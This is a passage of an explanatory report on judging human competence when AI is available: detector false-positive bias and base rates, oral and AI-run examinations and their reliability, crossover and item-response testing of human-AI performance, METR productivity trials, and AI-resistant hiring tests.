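A detector with a low average error rate can still have a high one for particular groups. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no errors on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity. People with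 a smaller vocabulary tend to use common words, to which a language model also assigns the highest probabilities.

The researchers then had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. The detectors flagged far fewer of the revised essays, so using AI made them look more human. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors wrongly flagged more of them.

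Current commercial detectors seem to have reduced this problem. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had to submit English test scores. But these applicants were applying to a selective master's programme taught in English, so the result may not hold for people with weaker English. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper also raises the possibility that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but notes that the evidence so far is anecdotal.

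The pattern may also differ by language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. A detector that relied on predictability would therefore be less likely to flag the non-native speakers' essays as AI-written.

Free detectors remain a serious risk. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Four detectors based directly on how predictable each token is flagged almost every manuscript, while four others flagged fewer than 1 percent. The first four are probably badly calibrated for academic prose rather than biased against non-native speakers, and the study had no native speakers for comparison. Still, a lecturer who checks a student's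 thesis with a free detector could get either verdict, depending on which detector they choose.

Park and colleagues also tested the detectors on versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had professionally edited. The editing service prohibited AI rewriting, so the detectors should have classified both versions the same way. Yet human editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2 to 31.6 percent and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent.

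### From error rates to accusations

An examiner who has just received a flag needs to know how likely it is that the writer is honest, which depends on the base rate as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written ones, and a university uses it on 1,000 essays:

| | 200 are AI-written | 20 are AI-written |
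|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 16 (2% of 800) | 19.6 (2% of 980) |
| Flags that are wrong | 16 / 196 = 8% | 19.6 / 37.6 = 52% |
| AI-written essays missed | 20 | 2 |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, most accusations based only on a flag would be wrong.

The university doesn't know the base rate, but can estimate it from the number of flags:

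base rate = (share of essays flagged − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate)

If the detector flags 196 of the 1,000 essays, the estimate is (0.196 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 20 percent. If it flags 38, the estimate is 2 percent. If it flags only about 20, most of those flags are probably false, since it would be expected to flag that many even if nobody had used AI. The estimate works only if the two error rates apply to these students and this kind of essay.

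The base rate of AI use seems to have been high in the admissions study. GPTZero flagged 29.4 percent of the 2025 essays as AI-written with high confidence, although the programme prohibited AI. If its false positive rate was still no more than 0.3 percent, fewer than 1 in 100 of these flags would be wrong. In a small seminar where hardly anyone uses AI, most of the same detector's flags could be doubtful.

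If 20 of every 1,000 essays were AI-written, a university that wanted no more than 5 percent of its flags to be wrong would need a detector with a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a detector met this standard, the university would have to test it on about 3,000 human-written essays without a single error. Pangram 4's result on web pages is good enough, but a university would need similar evidence for its own students' work.

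Errors also accumulate over a degree. A student who writes 40 essays, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a false flag, has a 55 percent chance of at least one. At 0.1 percent per essay, the chance is 4 percent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a student whose style resembles AI writing in one essay will probably write the next in the same style. Such a student may get several false flags while most others get none.

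For the same reason, a flag from a second detector is weaker evidence than it appears. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 2 percent of human-written essays, and their errors were independent, both would flag the same human-written essay only 4 times in 10,000. But if both respond to the same plain vocabulary, the second may mostly repeat the first one's mistake. An examiner would usually learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the student's drafts or a conversation about the essay.

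## Questioning people about their work

Logs, watermarks and detectors provide evidence about a piece of work and how someone made it. An examiner can also question a person live about work they submitted, to check that they understand it and could have made it. This is called oral verification.

### Understanding now and authorship then

Questioning a student shows what the student understands that day, not who wrote the work weeks earlier. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where a computing teacher described a student who could answer every question about code that an AI had clearly written. The teacher felt that the grade should be lower but couldn't say why. Others replied that it depended on the course's rules. They said the student had used AI well if the course allowed it, and that otherwise any penalty should be for breaking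 the rule, not for the oral performance.

People can also fail to explain work they wrote themselves. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a study from before ChatGPT in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed automated tests struggled to explain their own code. Suppose a fifth of a class had an AI write their programs, and 60 percent of those students can't explain them. If a third of the other students can't explain theirs, about seven in ten of the students who fail the questioning wrote their own code.

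Some answers are better evidence of authorship than others. Teachers at the workshop said that a student who hands in incomplete code and misunderstands it is very different from one who hands in flawless code and can't explain what a variable is. One teacher had asked a student which key produced the emoji in their code, and got no answer. The teachers were giving impressions, not measurements, so an examiner who suspects misconduct should still look for drafts or a process log.

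Explaining a piece of work is easier than making it. A student may follow an AI's proof line by line without being able to prove anything similar. Asking them to change or extend the work tests more of the skill needed to make it, but a supervised test better shows what they can produce from scratch.

### How to question someone

Take the student in the invented log, who typed 24 percent of an essay on closing a town's main street to cars. An examiner could proceed like this:

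1. Choose a few points in the essay where the writer had to make a decision. Draw them at random from a longer list, so that students who have already had their turn can't tell the others what to expect.
2. Ask for reasons and rejected alternatives. This student deleted one of the AI's arguments as irrelevant to the town, and should be able to say what it was. The finished essay doesn't contain the answer.
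3. Change an assumption and ask what follows. If the main street were the only route to the hospital, which arguments would still hold?
4. Score each answer against a written rubric.
5. Have a second person score the answers independently before the two compare notes.
6. Record the session, with the student's consent, so that the second rater can work from the recording and the student can appeal.

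The rubric should give more credit for reasons than for description. In the examination that Sarne and colleagues ran at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, an answer scored 5 if it explained what the student's code did and why, 3 if it only described what the code did, and 1 if it contradicted the code or the student couldn't explain the code. Forgetting a variable's name did not bring an answer below 4.

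Examiners also need a rule for how much help they can give. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) gives full credit for a point a student makes after a general prompt, partial credit if the examiner had to ask about it specifically, and no credit if the student only repeats what the examiner said.

A sample exam on the website of *Viva*, an AI examiner built at New York University's Stern School of Business, shows how follow-up questions work. A student's team has built a model that flags hospital patients who are likely to be readmitted, and the examiner asks what she would change if it flagged twice as many patients as the nurses could call. She says she would flag only those at highest risk. The examiner then asks whether a call helps those patients most. She realises that it may not, and suggests comparing patients who got a call with similar ones who didn't.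 After another question, she notices that the nurses chose whom to call, so the groups may have differed from the start. Viva proposes a score of 2 out of 4 for experimental design, because she saw the problem once asked but didn't say how to get a fair comparison.

### Four forms of questioning

| Form | Usual time per student | Who asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis viva | One to three hours | Two or more academics | Too expensive for ordinary coursework |
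| Short interactive oral | 5 to 20 minutes | A teacher or assistant | Covers only a few points |
| Code walkthrough | 10 to 15 minutes | A teacher or trained assistant | Students can rehearse an explanation |
| AI voice examination | 20 to 30 minutes | An AI agent | Students who sit it at home can get help |

A thesis viva is long enough for examiners to follow up on a weak answer across several chapters. The interactive oral is a shorter version for coursework. *Scaling Interactive Oral Assessments for Large Class Sizes in Computer Science* (2026) describes it as a "free-flowing two-way conversation". Questions differ more between students when the conversation is freer, which makes their marks harder to compare.

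In a code walkthrough, students explain their program while looking at it. *Combating Harms of Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory course at Utah State University that allowed unlimited AI use but required a 15-minute walkthrough after every weekly assignment. The walkthrough counted for 70 percent of the assignment grade. Interviewing the 96 students took up to 24 hours per assignment, or a little over two hours for each of the 11 trained assistants.

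In the AI voice examination at NYU, one agent checks the student's identity, another asks about the student's project, and a third discusses a case from the course. Three language models then grade the transcript. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, used it as the final examination for two groups of undergraduates. With the first group, the agent asked several questions at once in 31 percent of its question turns and interrupted students who paused to think. It chose the same case in six of the first seven exams, although it had been told to choose at random. Students found its voice, which was cloned from a professor's conference speech, aggressive. For the second group, Ipeirotis and Rizakos switched to a calmer voice and used ordinary code to choose the case and to reject most turns that contained several questions. This lowered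 the rate of such turns to 11 percent, but the interruptions continued.

Universities are adopting oral examinations quickly. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that AI has prompted business schools in Europe to return to oral defences and handwritten assessments. Fortune (2026) describes a similar return in American colleges, and more than 1,000 students have now taken an exam with NYU's system. Their spread shows that teachers distrust written work and find questioning practical, but it takes trials to establish whether the marks are accurate.

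### Do examiners agree?

Human examiners often disagree about the same performance. Challen and Zilles cite research on a British medical examination in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about 1 in 25 pass-or-fail results. In another study they cite, 28 graders in introductory programming used the same rubric, but their grading had almost no reliability.

NYU had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each score the transcripts from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Each model then received the other two models' scores and reasons and could revise its own.

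| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Scores on which all three models agreed, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| The same, after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, before and after | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.90 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80. Only the scores after discussion reach that standard, and by then each model had seen the others' marks. In the autumn, Gemini was 3.25 points out of 20 more lenient than Claude before discussion and 1.08 points more lenient after it. Gemini may have responded to good arguments or just moved towards the majority, so the scores before discussion are a better measure of independent agreement.

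The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked the autumn exams. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the models' evidence for them. This check was informal and the instructor's agreement was not independent of the models, so Ipeirotis and Rizakos claim that the grading is promisingly reliable, not that it is valid.

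Even if graders agreed perfectly about a transcript, a second exam might give a different result. In the Bar-Ilan trial, an AI examiner questioned 247 students in an operating systems course about their own code. It asked three questions in 16 minutes, and students typed their answers. When the grading model marked 50 of the transcripts five more times, a transcript's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points out of 100. But students' scores on two different exercises, typically three weeks apart, had a correlation of only 0.31. The correlation was similar with human examiners, at 0.34 between two five-minute orals in a course of 628 students that Sarne and colleagues cite.

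Part of the difference between two exams is real, since a student may understand one program better than another. But an examiner who wants to measure competence across programs has to average out those differences too. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of k exams from the correlation r between two of them:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.31, the average of two exams has a reliability of 0.47, and reaching 0.80 takes nine exams. A short oral exam is therefore better for checking whether someone understands a particular piece of work than for ranking students by ability.

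### Do oral marks match other marks?

On the exercise that the whole Bar-Ilan class took, students' oral scores had a correlation of 0.42 with their average grades across the degree, but almost no correlation (−0.07) with the scores a separate AI reviewer gave their code. Students could use AI to write the code, so its quality may have revealed little about them. The course's automated tests were no better at distinguishing students, because at least half of every group scored 100.

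The average of two orals did slightly better, correlating at 0.47 with degree grades. Among 121 students with complete records, this was within the range of correlations for full-semester grades in three programming courses. That is a good result for 32 minutes of questioning, but no human examiner scored the same students for comparison. Longer answers tended to score higher, and allowing for length lowered the correlation on the main exercise from 0.42 to 0.35, so the scores may partly reflect how much students write.

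Trials that compare whole classes can show whether oral assessment changes what students learn, but not whether the oral marks are right. At Utah State, the share of code that students pasted rose from 61 to 68 percent after the course allowed AI and introduced walkthroughs. Scores on the written exams did not change significantly. The walkthroughs may have protected students' learning, but so may the course's move to video lectures and in-class exercises. *Effects of Oral Exams on Entry-Level STEM Mathematics Students* (Pampel, 2026) likewise found no significant difference in final scores between students with oral and traditional assessment, though its sample was small.

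### The cost of ten minutes each

Ten minutes with each of 300 students is 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. Examiners also have to find the next student, open the work and enter a mark. In the course of 628 students, staff spent about 180 hours on two five-minute orals each, or 8.6 minutes per exam. Adding the same 3.6 minutes to each ten-minute exam, and paying examiners the 25 dollars an hour that Ipeirotis and Rizakos assume, gives these costs:

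| | One examiner | Two examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning only | 50 hours, $1,250 | 100 staff hours, $2,500 |
| With other work | 68 hours, $1,700 | 136 staff hours, $3,400 |

Professors would cost much more. A cheaper compromise is for the second examiner to score recordings of one student in five, which adds only 10 hours of listening. This would show whether the first examiner is unusually strict or lenient, though it wouldn't correct every mark.

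At NYU's planning rate of about 11 cents a minute, an AI voice agent could question and grade all 300 students for about $330. Typed exams cost a similar amount or less. Bar-Ilan paid at most $1.37 per sitting for its models, and Challen and Zilles paid about $0.25 for 20 minutes. These exams also take staff time. Writing a new one at NYU took four to eight hours, and a teaching assistant at Bar-Ilan spent about 40 hours running the system over the semester. Staff must also review doubtful grades. The rule Ipeirotis and Rizakos propose would have flagged one of their 37 spring students, but one case is too few to predict the workload for 300.

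### Who loses marks unfairly

Examiners may reward fluency instead of understanding. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, notes that some marking schemes include criteria such as "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". He recommends deleting them unless the programme explicitly assesses public speaking as a professional standard, as in the performing arts. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, report that staff at the London School of Economics already distinguish communication skills from understanding. But students still have to speak to show what they know, and some have had far more practice at academic discussion. Wright and Ji argue that universities should teach communication skills and let students practise before an exam counts.

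About one percent of adults stammer. Hurst argues that giving students who stammer 25 percent more time doesn't resolve a silent block or ease the pressure of a live performance. Excusing them would deprive them of practice, so he suggests recorded presentations followed by written questions. That would help, but students who have hours to answer could also ask an AI. For students who can type comfortably, live typed questioning on a locked-down computer, as at Bar-Ilan, reduces both the difficulty of speaking and the opportunity to use AI.

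Anxiety affects many more students. At NYU, 83 percent of those who answered the autumn survey found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. In spring, after the changes, 63 percent did. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations, though, found it less stressful than a typical exam. Practice may help. Challen and Zilles cite courses in which stress fell after the first oral exam. Bar-Ilan students who took the AI exam on the first exercise rated it below their expectations, and ratings improved only on the last exercise, when nearly everyone was taking it for the second time.

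Working in a second language slows people down even when they know the subject. One international student at NYU said the difficulty was expressing thoughts in English under pressure. NYU added a live transcript to help students catch mishearings, but this doesn't make it easier for them to express their thoughts. Bar-Ilan offered its exam in Hebrew or English, and 22 students used English. Ipeirotis and Rizakos have not tested whether scores are fair across groups of students, so the size of any remaining penalty is unknown.

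About a third of the students who answered Utah State's survey complained that some assistants marked more harshly or asked harder questions than others. Training assistants together can reduce these differences. In one course described at the computing workshop, 10 to 15 assistants sat in on the first reviews together and practised on earlier years' projects before working separately. An AI examiner can apply the same instructions to everyone, but then a single mistake can affect a whole class. Bar-Ilan's AI code reviewer wrongly deducted points from 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file the staff had supplied. Students' appeals revealed the error, and the course corrected everyone's marks. All five appeals against oral scores also succeeded, which is a good reason to keep transcripts and a human appeals process.

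### Preparing with AI

Before the exam, a student can paste their essay into a chatbot, ask for likely questions and rehearse the answers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos reply that someone who practises until they can handle arbitrary follow-up questions has learned the material. This is a good answer if the examiner wants to know what the student understands, but not if the rules required the student to write the essay alone. It also depends on the questions going beyond what a student can memorise. At Bar-Ilan, staff removed topics students could answer from the assignment instructions, and the examiner asked what the code would do if an input or condition changed.

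Help during the exam is a more serious problem, because the student may understand nothing. NYU's students took the exam at home and recorded themselves on a webcam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that neither the video nor the transcript would reveal that a fluent student was repeating an AI's answers heard through an earpiece. Bar-Ilan used a locked-down computer in a room with two cameras, and the instructor checked about five minutes of each hour of video. An in-person conversation with a human examiner makes secret help harder still, but only if the examiner checks for earpieces and camera glasses.

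## Testing people with and without AI

An oral examination can show whether someone understands a particular piece of work. An examiner can directly measure how well they perform with and without AI by setting new tasks under both conditions. The examiner can also have the AI attempt the tasks alone to get a baseline.

### Giving everyone both tests

If one group works alone and another works with AI, the examiner learns the average difference but not how much AI helps any one person. In a crossover design, everyone does both. The examiner prepares two sets of tasks, tries them out to check that they are about equally hard, and assigns people at random to four groups:

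| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, alone | Set B, with AI |
| 2 | Set B, alone | Set A, with AI |
| 3 | Set A, with AI | Set B, alone |
| 4 | Set B, with AI | Set A, alone |

Each set appears equally often in both conditions, so if set B is harder, it lowers both averages by the same amount. Varying the order similarly balances out the effect of practice. Suppose AI adds 20 points, and everyone scores 4 points higher in their second session because they know what to expect. People who start alone will score 24 points higher with AI, and those who start with AI will score 16 points higher with it, which averages to 20. If everyone had started alone, the examiner would have reported a gain of 24 points.

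If using AI affects the next session but working alone doesn't, varying the order won't remove that effect. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had just worked with AI scored lower on an unaided quiz. If starting with AI lowered people's later solo scores by 6 points, the difference in groups 3 and 4 would be 22 points instead of 16, and the overall average would be 23. The examiner can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, though that estimate is less precise. The examiner can also test each person in only one condition, as many trials of risky skills do.

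Everyone should use the same AI, with the same version and settings, because differences in their results may otherwise come from the AI. Supervision matters most when people work without AI, since about a third of the participants in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used AI after being told not to. People should also practise with the AI before the test and learn after each practice task whether their answer was right. Berger and colleagues argue that such feedback helps people recognise reliable information, so a low score without it may only show that the person is new to the AI.

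### Ability, difficulty and the logistic curve

A raw percentage is a poor measure of ability if some people get harder questions than others. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that designers of standardised tests use, estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each person. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

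chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. As ability increases, the chance rises along an S-shaped logistic curve that is steep in the middle and flattens near 0 and 100 percent.

Take a question of difficulty 1 and a person whose solo ability is 0. Their chance of answering it alone is 1 / (1 + e^1), or 27 percent. If their joint ability is 1.5, their chance with AI is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62 percent. The gain in ability is 1.5 whatever the question, but the gain in percentage points depends on how hard the question is:

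| Difficulty | Alone (ability 0) | With AI (ability 1.5) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 97% | 9 points |
| 1 | 27% | 62% | 35 points |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 6 points |

An examiner who used only easy questions would conclude that AI barely helps this person.

The examiner sees only right and wrong answers, so a program estimates people's abilities and the questions' difficulties by finding the values that make those answers most likely. It gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. The simple version assumes that a question is equally difficult in both conditions and that only the person's ability changes. This is a strong assumption, because AI may make a calculation trivial but help little with a moral judgement. The score for working with AI therefore depends on the mix of questions in the test.

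### Riedl and Weidmann's two abilities

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item response theory to estimate the ability of 667 people working alone separately from their ability working with an AI. The participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

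Solo ability and ability with AI turned out to be distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives the statistics from a later version of the study. On a measure of how well a model predicts answers it has not seen, treating the abilities as separate scored better by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2. A solo test therefore doesn't fully determine how well someone will do with AI, but it is still informative, because the people with the highest solo ability also performed best with AI. Those with lower ability gained the most from AI, which narrowed the gap without closing it.

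People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they didn't seem to be just copying its answers. The gain was 0.80 on the model's scale (95 percent interval 0.59 to 1.01), enough to raise a 27 percent chance of success to 45 percent. The people who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve.

Riedl and Weidmann link joint ability to perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else knows and adapt to it. People who were better at it did better with AI but no better alone. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* gives examples from the study. Some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without telling it what the question was. Others said they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old. The quality of the AI's answers also varied with moment-to-moment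 changes in a person's perspective-taking.

Nobody assigned people to take the AI's perspective, so the link may have another cause. For example, people who explain the problem carefully may just be trying harder. Riedl and Rosas also say that people with a perspective-taking score of zero got no benefit from AI, but the interval for that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which includes a benefit nearly as large as the average improvement on the questions the AI couldn't solve.

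### A baseline that depends on the prompt

Riedl and Weidmann call their gains synergy, but gains over people working alone show only augmentation. Whether the human-AI pairs also beat the AI working alone depends on how researchers questioned the AI.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, describe an experiment with the same two models, subjects and sequence of tests, which was probably the source of Riedl and Weidmann's data. They tested the AI alone in two main ways. In one, it had to answer with a single letter. In the other, it could write a normal reply, from which a program extracted the answer. Weighting their results for each subject by the number of questions gives these averages:

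| Share of answers that were right | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, single letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, normal reply | 87% | 64% |
| People with the AI | 78% | 69–73% |

Northeastern University's article gives the AI-alone scores as 71 and 39 percent, the same as the single-letter results. People working with GPT-4o scored 7 points above the model's single-letter result but 9 points below its result with normal replies, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The second comparison shows augmentation without synergy, the usual pattern in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

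People working with Llama beat both baselines on average. But most of their lead over Llama's normal replies came from moral reasoning, where people scored 79 percent alone and 72 to 74 percent with Llama. An average over several subjects can therefore look like synergy even when most of the lead comes from a subject in which people do at least as well without AI.

The plain averages also show gains over people alone of about 20 points for GPT-4o and 9 to 12 for Llama, well below Riedl and Weidmann's 29 and 23. The logistic curve may explain the difference, because the gain estimated for a question of medium difficulty will be larger than an average that includes many very easy and very hard questions.

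Chang and colleagues also looked at why people did worse with GPT-4o than it did alone. They examined over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36 percent of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked a different question or left out something essential. But when people succeeded on questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong alone, it had given them the right answer about half the time. So an AI that can't solve a question alone may solve it when a person words it differently.

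Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, which made wording especially important. They wanted to imitate someone with a question in their head, and they treated the AI-alone test as a stand-in for pasting. An office worker with a document open can usually paste it in, so the experiment may overstate how much perspective-taking matters in such work.

### Scores for one person and one model

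In ChatBench, all participants answered three questions alone before answering nine with AI, so practice or tiredness could have affected the measured gain. Half of them also tried each of the nine alone before using AI. After using it, they corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed 10 percent of their right ones to wrong ones. Some of the corrections might have come from having a second attempt rather than from the AI.

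Results for a group of 667 people can be precise even when each person's result is not. Under the simplest item response model, n questions pitched exactly at a person's ability give an estimate of that ability with a standard error of 2/√n. If someone answers three questions alone and nine with AI, the standard error of the difference is √(4/3 + 4/9), or about 1.3, so a true gain of 1.5 would be hard to distinguish from no gain. Reducing the error to 0.5 would take 32 well-chosen questions in each condition. Statistical models can use other people's results to stabilize the estimate, but an employer who rejects an applicant should have evidence about that applicant.

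Each participant used only one AI, so it is also unclear whether those who did best with GPT-4o would have done best with Llama. A high joint-ability score may reflect a general skill at working with AI, or a style of asking that happened to suit one model. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the data can't distinguish between the two.

Group averages can't show whether people would rank in the same order if they used a different model. With normal replies, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by about 25 points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 5 to 9 points. The order of individuals could have stayed the same or changed completely while the gap narrowed. To find out, researchers would have to give each person several models in random order and see whether the same people did well with all of them. Results with two models would still be a weak basis for predicting results with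 a third. Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that item response models can distort conclusions about AI when the set of models is small.

Newer systems may also require different skills from the people using them. When a model asks for missing information, the person has to do less perspective-taking, while an agent that works for an hour requires the person to specify the goal well and check a long result. Until researchers test people across several systems, they should report the name of the model, the tools it had and the date of the test with any joint-ability score.

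### What developers believed and what the clock showed

Asking people how much AI helps them would be much easier than testing them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that tested how well asking works. The trial's 16 experienced programmers worked on mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed. When it was, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

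Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer with AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The interval around the slowdown was wide, from 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown contradicts what they believed. A programmer does each task only once, so they can't compare how long it takes with and without AI.

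The slowdown is now history, because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and over 800 tasks. For the original programmers, AI now reduced the time by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new ones the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. But in its February 2026 update, METR called the trial an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without it:

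- Some programmers refused to take part, since they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably put off others.
- Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of them.
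- Programmers who used agents often did something else while the agent worked, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

A trial underestimates the benefit of AI if programmers withhold the tasks on which it would help most. Suppose a programmer's tasks are of equal length, and AI saves 60 percent of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest, for an overall saving of 30 percent. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks on which AI would help, those tasks make up only a third of the trial, and the measured saving falls to 20 percent. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimate. A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speedups of between 5 and 25 percent, depending on the tasks and programmers. Its estimate was about 20 percent with values deliberately chosen to favour a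 large effect.

METR also believes that programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so. That is plausible, but the same kind of judgement misled the programmers in the first trial.

Researchers who don't run a trial have trouble estimating what people would have done without AI. In another study from February 2026, METR used transcripts of seven of its own staff working with Claude Code to estimate how much time the agent saved. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the study's author treats them as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. People may use an agent for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day has saved a day only if they would have built it anyway. For this reason,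 when METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it asked how much more value they created with AI as well as how much faster they worked.

People can't withhold tasks that an examiner sets. The examiner should still agree on the tasks and the pay with them before anyone learns which condition comes first, and should count unfinished tasks instead of dropping them. The examiner should also score quality as well as time, because some programmers in METR's second trial wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

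### Hiring with or without AI

An employer has to decide whether applicants may use AI in a test. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells applicants to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless the company says otherwise. One exception is the company's test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips.

The engineer who designed that test, Hume (2026), in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, explains how successive versions of Claude defeated it. Applicants had to speed up a program on a simulated chip and could use any AI they liked. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. Hume tested each version with Claude working alone:

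| Test | Result of Claude alone |
|---|---|
| First version, four hours | Claude Opus 4 beat almost all applicants |
| Second version, two hours, starting where Opus 4 had struggled | Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant |
| A new problem about rearranging data, never used | Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think |
| Puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions | Opus 4.5 failed |

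The best score on the second version came from an applicant who used Claude 4 heavily. A newer model matched that score working alone, so an applicant could match it too by giving the model the task and waiting. The test could still identify people who were worse than Claude, but not people who would add anything to Claude's work.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected this partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, and partly because the company's engineers still contributed a lot when working with AI, so a test should be able to show that contribution. Others suggested passing only applicants who did substantially better than Claude alone. That is the right comparison for someone who will work with Claude, but people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem. Hume worried that they would always be behind Claude, and that their best strategy might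 be to let Claude work and watch.

Hume chose the puzzles because little in Claude's training would resemble them. Applicants may still use AI, for example to build a tool for finding errors, and deciding whether to do so is part of the test. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' previous work well. But if the AI can't solve the puzzles, an applicant's score with AI depends mostly on what they can do alone. The test also resembles the job much less than it used to, because the job now involves difficult debugging, designing systems and checking Claude's code. Hume regrets this but found those skills hard to test objectively in a short time.

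People could still outperform Claude when they had more time. Anthropic published the original problem as an open challenge, and the fastest human solution at the time was well ahead of anything Claude had achieved, even after many hours. A two-hour test can miss a contribution that would appear over a week, so an employer may learn more about what a person and AI can do together from a paid trial project than from a harder puzzle.

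The choice between a test with AI and one without can change who gets the job. Suppose the AI alone scores 78 on an employer's test, and two applicants get these scores:

| | Alone | With AI | Difference made to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 70 | 80 | +2 |
| Second applicant | 50 | 86 | +8 |

The second applicant is the better choice for work done entirely with this AI, if the test can reliably distinguish 80 from 86. The first may be better for work where someone has to take over when the AI fails. If next year's model scores 88 alone, the scores with AI will be out of date, but the solo scores will still measure what each applicant could do unaided.

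An employer who needs to know how well applicants work both with and without AI should test both, and supervise the test without AI. An unsupervised take-home test that forbids AI gives an advantage to applicants who ignore the rule, and the employer may hire one of them believing the score shows what they can do alone.

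## Deciding whether to award a credential

Few employers can test applicants as thoroughly as Anthropic tests its engineers, so many rely on degrees and professional qualifications. According to Schools Week's *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating*, employers who see a grade trust it to reflect what the student can do. A university therefore has to decide what it is promising them. For a civil engineering degree, the promise might be that a graduate can:

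- estimate by hand whether a calculated load is plausible
- design a bridge with the software engineers normally use, including AI
- explain to a client why the design is safe.

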